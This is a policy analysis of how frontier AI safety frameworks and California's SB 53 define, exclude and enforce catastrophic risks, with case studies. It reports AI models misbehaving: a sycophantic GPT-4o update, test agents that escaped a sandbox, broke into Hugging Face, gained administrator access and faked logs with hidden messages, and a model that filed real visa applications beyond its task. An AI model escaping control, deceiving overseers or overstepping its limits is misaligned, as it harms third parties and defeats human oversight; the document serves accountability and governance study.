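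Requiring a risk to be measurable probably excludes concentration of power, for which no developer has a standard test. It also excludes nuclear weapons, if OpenAI is right that nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting. Because developers build most of the tests, a developer that never tries to measure a harm can keep excluding it as unmeasurable. OpenAI's wording reduces this problem a little, since its criterion is whether the company could build or adopt a test, and a company acting in good faith would have to try.

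The severity test clearly excludes many harms to individuals, such as the sexualised images of real people that xAI's chatbot Grok generated. Whether it also excludes discrimination and mental health harms depends on whether the company adds them up across all users. If a product with a billion users caused two extra deaths a year for every million users, the total would be 2,000 deaths a year, which would meet the Preparedness Framework's figure of thousands of deaths. The 50-death figure in the Frontier Governance Framework wouldn't cover them, because it counts deaths from a single incident.

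Discrimination is more likely to fail the "net new" test. Employers and lenders discriminated long before AI, and a developer can argue that its model only continues the practice. Propaganda has an equally long history. But OpenAI's version of the test takes scale and cost into account, so a campaign that holds a separate, personal conversation with each of ten million voters might well count as new.

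The last test is whether the harm is immediate or can't be remedied. Discrimination probably fails, because a company can compensate someone whom its model unfairly rejected for a job, and can retrain the model. Mental health is less clear. A suicide is irreversible, but the developer can still correct the model afterwards, so the result depends on whether "remedy" refers to the victim or the product. Concentration of power could pass easily, because a group that controls the courts and the army can prevent anyone from undoing its actions.

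OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, although nobody has seen it cause severe harm and it would do so largely by bringing on other dangers sooner. A strict reader of OpenAI's criteria could exclude it as easily as manipulation, which suggests that the criteria leave the company a lot of room for judgement. Its inclusion also counts against the idea that OpenAI drops whatever risks are expensive to address, because a limit on self-improvement would restrict some of the company's most valuable work.

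### The case for a short list

The industry's fullest defence of short lists is the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It describes frontier frameworks as an extra layer on top of the broader risk policies that many developers already have. What the extra layer adds is the possibility of stopping a model's development or release. The Forum would reserve that for risks with four features:

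- The model makes harm more likely than existing tools such as search engines do.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale.
- There is a credible path to it, even if it is unlikely.
- It could happen at once or be impossible to reverse.

The Forum argues that companies usually learn from accidents, but with these risks, waiting for the first accident may be too late. Companies also have limited staff and money, so they should put the most into preventing the worst outcomes. The Forum adds that governments broadly agree about these dangers, while views of other AI risks may vary between cultures. It sees a consensus emerging around three domains: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattack, and advanced autonomous behaviour. Every member covers at least two, and the Forum expects the list to change with the evidence.

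Much of this is sensible, since halting all work on a model would be a strange response to evidence that it slightly favours male job applicants. The Forum treats a listed risk as one that may require a halt, but a register could attach smaller duties to smaller risks. OpenAI's research tier shows that a register can list a risk without attaching the full set of duties to it. For discrimination, a developer could promise to test before each release, publish the result and fix anything above a stated level.

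The consensus is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it consists largely of choices that the Forum's own members made. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, addressed a similar defence in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, his review of OpenAI's April 2025 changes. He complained that "Key risk areas are being downgraded and excluded". He accepted that other developers do some of the things he criticised, but answered that the actual risk does not depend on how a developer compares with its peers.

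Fortune (2025) reported that several other experts praised the revision for its clearer risk categories and its greater attention to self-replication and to models that evade safeguards. Their praise is compatible with the complaint, because OpenAI improved its coverage of autonomous AI in the same revision that stopped specifically evaluating persuasion, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported.

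The Forum also cites national risk registers as a precedent. The UK register classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds in damage. But the UK government uses that level to rank the risks in the register, which include many lesser ones. A frontier framework that followed this model would list many risks and rate only a few of them as catastrophic.

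The Forum's best argument is that leaving a risk out of a frontier framework doesn't mean ignoring it, because a company's other policies will deal with it. When a harm outside the list happens, outsiders can check whether those policies dealt with it.

### Sycophancy and emotional reliance at OpenAI

One such harm came ten days after OpenAI published the current edition of the Preparedness Framework. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and on 2 May it published a long account of what had gone wrong.

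OpenAI had tested the update on benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and staff had tried the model by hand. Its safety tests covered misuse and the model's answers to high-stakes questions, including those about suicide. It also gave the update to a small share of users to see whether they preferred it. The company admitted that none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were already working on emotional reliance, but that work hadn't yet become part of the release process.

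Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the benchmarks looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI thought a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. It acknowledged that sycophancy could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and said it had learned how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

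The company promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to give testers' impressions more weight. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics looked good.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* describes an update of 3 October 2025, made with more than 170 mental health experts. By the company's own measure, 65% to 80% fewer responses fell short of its standards after the update. OpenAI also created new sets of test conversations for mental health and for emotional reliance, which it describes as unhealthy attachment to or dependence on ChatGPT. AI models graded the answers against OpenAI's policies, so the results depend on what the company counts as unhealthy attachment.

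OpenAI now regularly tests its models for emotional reliance. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results in a section on model safety, apart from the Preparedness Framework's tracked risks. Astra did better than its predecessor in all six categories of tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so the scores don't measure how often problems occur in ordinary use. The company also says its models shouldn't encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with them.

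The episode gives the Forum some support. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days and later did substantial work on distress, both without an entry in the Preparedness Framework. But under its other policies, OpenAI caught the problem only after release, a failure that an entry might have prevented. If OpenAI had listed sycophancy and set a threshold, it would have needed a test, and releasing the model despite a bad result would have broken a public promise. Emotional reliance is also harder to reverse than one bad update, because it can build up over months, and users who have become attached to a model may not want the company to change it.

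There is little sign that OpenAI left sycophancy out for advantage in April 2025. It seems to have misjudged the problem, and it published a detailed and embarrassing account of how. The later omission of emotional reliance is more clearly a choice, because OpenAI has had tests for it since October 2025 and can no longer exclude it as unmeasurable. The company may believe that the harm isn't severe enough or that it can be remedied, and either view is defensible.

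The choice affects what OpenAI would have to do after a bad result. Its cybersecurity entry required it to act on Astra, but neither of its frameworks sets a level of emotional reliance at which it would have to hold a model back.

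## How definitions and thresholds exclude a risk

A company can list a risk and still rarely have to act on it. Every framework that METR studied in August 2024 relied on capability thresholds, so a developer's duties for a listed risk mostly begin when a model meets a written condition. A company can make that condition hard to meet by requiring an enormous harm, or one that would be impossible without its model. It can also compare its model with a competitor's, or leave a crucial word undefined.

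### A high minimum of harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only "severe harm", which starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 sets a far lower minimum but adds conditions about how the harm comes about. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the statute, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of these outcomes in a single incident:

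- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of property.

The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
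- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes lawful activity by the federal government and doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as lost property. It requires a written framework only from developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

The bill originally set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Legislators had lowered the figure to 50 by the time of a later Assembly analysis.

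In a hypothetical case that could fall just outside the definition, a criminal gang uses a frontier model to attack the computer systems of several hospitals and demands a ransom. Ambulances are diverted and surgeons cancel operations. The $400 million in property damage is too little to meet the definition, so whether the attack qualifies depends on the number of people harmed.

| What happens | People killed or seriously injured | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
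|---|---|---|
| The model carries out one attack with no human supervision | 60 | Yes |
| The model carries out the same attack | 50 | No, because the statute requires more than 50 |
| A gang member reviews and approves each step | 60 | Probably not, because a human supervised the model |
| The model carries out twelve unsupervised attacks, each harming five people | 60 | Probably not, unless a court treats them as one incident |

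The difference between 50 and 60 victims probably matters little in practice. The statute covers foreseeable risks, and a developer that foresees attacks harming 50 people should also expect some to harm more.

The supervision condition matters much more, because it doesn't depend on the number of victims. The supervised attack would still seem to fall outside the definition if it harmed 6,000 people. The state could argue that a model the gang had tricked into ignoring its safety rules was "evading the control" of its developer, but that would stretch the meaning of the phrase. So a developer could arguably leave human-directed cyberattacks out of its framework and still comply with SB 53. OpenAI's framework covers more than the statute requires here, because its cyber safeguards mainly address misuse by people.

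OpenAI's framework sets a higher threshold for damage than California does, so it excludes more incidents on that measure. A cyberattack that killed nobody and did $50 billion in damage would be fifty times California's threshold but would not meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm".

A good practical argument for a high minimum is that serious safeguards take a lot of work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes two campaigns in which testers spent 3,526 hours attacking a single component of one model's cyber safeguards. No company could do that for every conceivable harm. Thresholds can also have consequences, as when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and required stronger safeguards for it.

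This argument justifies a minimum size of harm, but not conditions that exclude a harm however large it is, such as SB 53's condition on supervision. There may be other reasons for that condition, such as that criminal law already covers the human attacker, but prosecuting the attacker afterwards doesn't make the developer look for the risk beforehand.

### A requirement that the model be essential

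Meta's framework of February 2025 set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model reached the critical threshold only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) quote this definition in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and add that it's unclear how Meta put it into practice.

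Taken literally, the test is very hard to meet once several companies have similar models. Suppose three companies each release a model that can guide a novice through making the same pathogen. An attacker who can't use one can use another, so none of the three is essential and none counts as critical, though any of them would if it were the only one. The threshold therefore applies to the first company to reach a dangerous capability, and may stop applying to it when a second company catches up. For the same reason, Meta's own earlier model could keep its successor from meeting the test.

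The wording is also hard to apply to probabilities. A model that raised the yearly chance of an attack from 2% to 6% would triple the risk, but if an attack happened, nobody could say that it wouldn't have occurred without the model.

Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some jurisdictions reject that argument and hold every mine liable.

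Other documents use looser tests of causation. SB 53 requires only that the model "materially contribute" to the harm. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons requires that the model give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Either test could cover all three models in the pathogen example.

### Risk measured against competitors

Marginal risk is often the right thing to measure. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to calculate a model's total risk with confidence, but researchers can compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine. Williams and colleagues say the approach is generally sensible and that other industries use it. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art.

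The brief objects to using a competitor's model as the baseline. It found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks in October 2025 did so explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". By October 2024, Anthropic had extended it to any case where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The brief predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy. OpenAI's clause is in the edition of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI used for Astra.

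OpenAI may lower its safeguards in a domain if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

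The announcement is a useful check because outsiders would at least know what had happened. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the committee of company leaders that reviews safeguards, also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds when it decides whether a model's protections are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't promise to announce how much that comparison affected the decision.

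The comparison is difficult because a company has to know how capable a competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work, and competitors keep some of this secret. Companies struggle to judge even their own models. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them.

Suppose a company gets all of this right. The case for lowering its safeguards is then that a determined attacker will simply use the weaker model. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if three things are true:

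- Attackers know that the weaker model can help them.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

They consider the last condition unlikely, because two models may have different strengths. The argument works best when the attacker is well informed and anyone can download a dangerous model. Strict safeguards on a second model may then achieve very little.

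It fails for accidents. If a chatbot harms some of its users' mental health, a second chatbot with equally weak safeguards will harm some of its own users too, and the total will rise. It also fails for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, almost double the chance for one model.

Small increases can also add up. If each of ten companies in turn decides that raising the total risk by 5% is not "meaningful", the risk ends up 63% higher. Williams and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum has warned of this kind of "risk creep".

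When a threshold compares a model with its competitors, the baseline rises as the industry advances, and a model can become far more dangerous without exceeding it. A fixed baseline avoids much of this problem. OpenAI's biological threshold compares models with the tools of 2021, so it applies to more of them as they improve.

California's SB 53 excludes information that the public can already find in a substantially similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore use the exclusion by pointing to a textbook or a website, but not to a competitor's chatbot that gives the same answer.

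### Words without figures

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, stated as the likelihood and severity of a harm. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining one. The companies' thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

OpenAI puts figures on "severe". But in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it promises to deploy a model only if the remaining risks are within "acceptable levels", and gives no figure for those. It says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for every domain except manipulation and documents why it considers the risks acceptable, but the public can't learn from the framework what level would be unacceptable.

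Suppose OpenAI estimated that a model had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing 10,000 deaths, an average of one death a year. One executive might call this acceptable for a product with a billion users, while another might refuse any avoidable chance of a disaster that size. OpenAI could side with either and keep its promise.

Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated risk tolerance still sets one in effect through the safeguards it chooses. Outsiders have trouble examining that tolerance and can't easily tell when the company relaxes it.

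Companies asked to give a number for every risk can reasonably object that nobody knows the probability of an event that has never happened, and that a precise figure would be false precision. But Stelling and colleagues would also accept measurable conditions that aren't numerical, and companies can write specific conditions when they want to. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether AI produces a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This test sets when OpenAI's duties begin, but not how much risk it may accept once its safeguards are in place.

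### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, a disagreement over a few words in OpenAI's framework became a possible test case for SB 53. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had treated at launch as High for cybersecurity, the lower of its two thresholds. The model passed all three of OpenAI's main cyber tests. It solved 80% of the scenarios in a simulated network, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

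OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but couldn't rule it out. Sam Altman, however, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

The Preparedness Framework has a table that describes each risk in one column and lists its safeguards in the next. For High cyber capability, it requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against the model itself, which might, for example, sabotage OpenAI's research. The risk column describes how such a model could defeat the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

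The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken both its own framework and SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required misalignment safeguards. OpenAI disputed this, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in the system card. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy as well as High cyber capability. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, so the requirement didn't apply.

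The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. The safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a model's lack of autonomy as one of the claims it might make when assessing safeguards against misalignment. That suggests OpenAI should have made its case about autonomy in such an assessment, instead of using it to argue that no assessment was needed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review from April 2025, had already described cyber as "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment". Nolan also quoted a post by Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

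OpenAI's reading has some basis, since the risk column explains what the safeguards are for, and a model that can't act alone for long poses less of that risk. But the company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for autonomy and relied on substitute tests. A spokesperson told Nolan that those tests, and the judgement of internal experts, had shown no long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

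OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had dangerous cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. It also lacked a reliable test for autonomy, but there it concluded that the model didn't have enough to matter. The assumption about cyber capability activated safeguards against misuse that OpenAI had already spent months building. The same caution about autonomy would have required safeguards that it hadn't finished. By its own account, its monitoring of internal use checked the model's actions only afterwards and wouldn't have been adequate for a formal safeguards report.

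Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, scored the model's ability to sabotage AI research at 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. It also found low rates of covert deception. Its sabotage tests were short tasks in which testers told the model to cause damage, so they don't establish that the model had long-range autonomy.

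Under SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the fine depends on how severe the violation is. A developer can be fined for breaching its framework, failing to publish a required document, failing to report certain incidents, or misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The statute exempts misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exemption for breaching a framework. The claim of ambiguity might therefore help OpenAI more against a charge of misleading the public than against the Midas Project's main charge.

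The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public ruling on the allegation appears to have followed.

OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, which it is now rewriting. By August 2026, OpenAI had introduced stronger monitoring for its most capable models. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. This is much closer to what the safeguards column had required in February. But OpenAI had written in the April 2025 edition that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and Astra reached Critical before the update.

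Since May, OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 has been the Frontier Governance Framework. The second tier of its cyber entry repeats most of the definition of High capability, but the entry does not require safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI released a similar model today, the Midas Project would probably have to argue about whether the remaining risk was "acceptable".

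## Internal testing and other activity outside the register

Even a clear threshold has no effect on activities that a register doesn't cover. At the Seoul summit, developers promised to assess risks at every stage of a model's life, but the registers they later wrote cover only certain models at certain stages. If a listed danger arises outside that coverage, such as in a test of an unreleased model, the register may not require the developer to do anything.

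OpenAI's two registers differ in how much internal activity they cover. The Preparedness Framework sets conditions on internal deployment and on further development of a Critical model. The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's official register under SB 53, is narrower and covers internal use only "in some cases".

Capability thresholds also create a timing problem. A developer has to test a model to learn whether it needs stronger safeguards, and may switch off the model's existing safeguards to measure its full hacking ability. The model is then least restricted before any new duty begins. A developer could avoid this by assuming that every new model meets the threshold, and containing it accordingly, until tests show otherwise.

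### What SB 53 requires before release

Under the text that AGORA reproduces, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, except when the purpose is mainly development or evaluation. A large developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessments for a model only if it deploys the model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model that never leaves the company.

| Activity | What a large developer's framework must describe | What the developer must publish about the model |
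|---|---|---|
| Training | How it protects unreleased models from theft or tampering | Nothing before release |
| Safety testing | How it tests for dangerous capabilities, but not specifically how it contains a model during a test | A summary of the results, at release |
| Internal use | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including from a model that gets around oversight | Nothing, though the state receives a confidential summary |
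| Release | How it reviews risks and safeguards before deciding | A transparency report |

The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and using a model, so it doesn't exclude tests. But the statute doesn't define "internal use", and a developer could argue that testing a model isn't the same as using it.

The statute also requires developers only to describe their approach, so a developer that openly describes a narrow one may still have complied. The statute lists circumvention of oversight as one example of a risk from internal use, while OpenAI applies its processes to internal use only for risks of that kind.

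Developers send the confidential summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't use them to find out what a published framework leaves out.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

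OpenAI had listed this danger in general terms. Its Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws without human guidance. One break-in doesn't show that a model can do this across many well-defended systems, however. The entry for High capability describes a model that defeats the company's own controls.

The Preparedness Framework came closest to imposing a duty, because it required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could argue that a test isn't a deployment, although around 1,200 agents communicated through a message board they had found, and 700 joined the attack. In February it had also argued that the requirement applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy. That argument would be hard to repeat for agents that, according to the state of California, kept up an attack for about two and a half days.

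The Frontier Governance Framework lacks this requirement, so the register that California could enforce was weaker on this point than the one OpenAI had written for itself.

OpenAI had reason to expect something like this. Ariel Herbert-Voss, its first security hire, told KQED that the job had focused partly on what would happen when models could cheat their way through the infrastructure around them. KQED also gave the example of Anthropic's Mythos model. When a researcher asked an early version to escape from a sealed-off system, it did so and then went further than the request.

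### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds of incident, and legislators narrowed three of them in the bill's last weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out the July 2025 draft.

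| What happens | July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses | Reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or damage to rights in money or property | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
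| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit deception | Reportable | Reportable only if it also demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A catastrophic risk results in actual harm | Reportable | Reportable |

The Hugging Face attack was a loss of control, but nobody reported a death or injury, and nobody has estimated the damage at close to the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk. Under the July draft, financial damage to Hugging Face could have been enough.

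Deception is the harder case. METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes deception only in a test designed to produce it, and OpenAI was testing hacking. The remaining question is whether the agents' deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the state could reasonably have argued that it did.

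State officials didn't take that view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR published its findings later that month. Afterwards, a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't intended to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this one didn't meet the test for deception.

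The July draft would also have required developers to explain how, if at all, they excluded certain models from their safety protocols, and to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The final law dropped the first requirement and made the assessments confidential. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the confidentiality and the narrower incident categories among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

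It is unknown who asked for each change. San Francisco Public Press reported that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in discussions. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, held talks with TechNet, a trade group. Wiener's staff told the newspaper they could not say who had made the individual edits.

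Legislators had an alternative in the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, which covered incidents that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had yet been hurt. Wiener told Mission Local that his own earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered the attack. He was running for Congress when he made this claim about his own bill, but SB 1047 would at least have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 does not.

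### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how it tests its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI gave assurances that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain the models.

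The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards during training and testing. It says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations.

In its complaint, California says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reported that, according to the state, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed roughly two-thirds of them.

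The number is hard to interpret without a definition of "loss of control", which might mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden website to a break-in at another company. Developers that search their logs more thoroughly will also find more incidents. The state says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and responded to subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

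In the complaint's caption, the state cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public authorities to act against a public nuisance. The state does not cite SB 53 there, but the law could still matter indirectly, because the state can use section 17200 to pursue breaches of other laws.

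These older laws suit the case better in some ways, because the state doesn't have to show that a misleading statement concerned catastrophic risk and can ask for more than SB 53's fines. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

The complaint also shows a limit to what a company gains by leaving an activity out of its register. If its framework doesn't mention testing, it makes no promise about testing that the company could break. But consumer law may still apply if the company tells the public that its tests are secure and omits escapes it knows about, because that is a half-truth. A cautious company might respond by giving fewer assurances instead of running safer tests.

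OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, which contradicts the state's account of an obstructed investigation.

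His point about other labs has some support, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after OpenAI did. The problem therefore looks less specific to OpenAI, but their disclosures don't refute the allegation that OpenAI described its own tests misleadingly.

### OpenAI's request to amend SB 53

On 21 August, three months before the lawsuit, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the change would require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

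OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. The Hugging Face attack fits this definition closely, but other incidents don't. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) opens with an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. OpenAI's definition would probably exclude this incident, because the model doesn't seem to have bypassed any security control or obtained anything confidential.

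The definition also excludes attacks on the developer. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's critical systems. OpenAI's proposed cybersecurity requirements might help prevent such an attack, but it wouldn't count as a serious incident because it involves no third party.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends much broader rules. They would cover both incidents and near misses during training, evaluation and internal use, and would require independent investigations of the serious ones. GovAI also suggests trying out safe harbours to protect developers that report early and candidly. These would reduce one of the main risks of disclosure, which is that a plaintiff or regulator will use the report against the developer.

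Critics questioned OpenAI's motives. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the specific request, but found OpenAI's claim to support SB 53 "a little funny" given how it had behaved while the bill was under debate. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that OpenAI could advertise its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote more broadly that AI companies couldn't condemn an irresponsible race while fighting sensible rules.

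Another criticism is that the request would hurt competitors. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said that the costs of monitoring and extra staff could form a "moat" around established developers. He added that the protections might also be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had told Newsom that early-stage companies often can't absorb compliance costs that large ones can.

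SB 53's revenue threshold weakens the moat argument. It already exempts smaller developers from the law's framework duties, so most start-ups would also escape new duties of the same kind unless legislators lowered the threshold. OpenAI may simply have asked for rules it was already preparing to follow. If so, the rules would require little extra work from OpenAI but could still improve safety at rivals that had done less.

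OpenAI made the request in the final days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether legislators could act in time. Hoefer reports that in October a new White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and began designing a process for doing so, and that three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training. But at the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

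### Whether EU law would require a report

OpenAI also notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers and consultants disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The Act defines a serious incident more broadly than California does. Its definition includes deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. But the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, so a provider could argue that a break-in wasn't serious enough to qualify.

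A provider might also argue that the Act doesn't cover the model. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article about unreleased models on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer also becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market, so even a very damaging experimental model could fall outside the reporting duty.

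In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the EU AI Act's scope because it stays in-house. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required OpenAI to file its report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

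OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. This mix may matter, because the exclusion for research and development would be easier to invoke if a similar attack involved only models that no customer had used.

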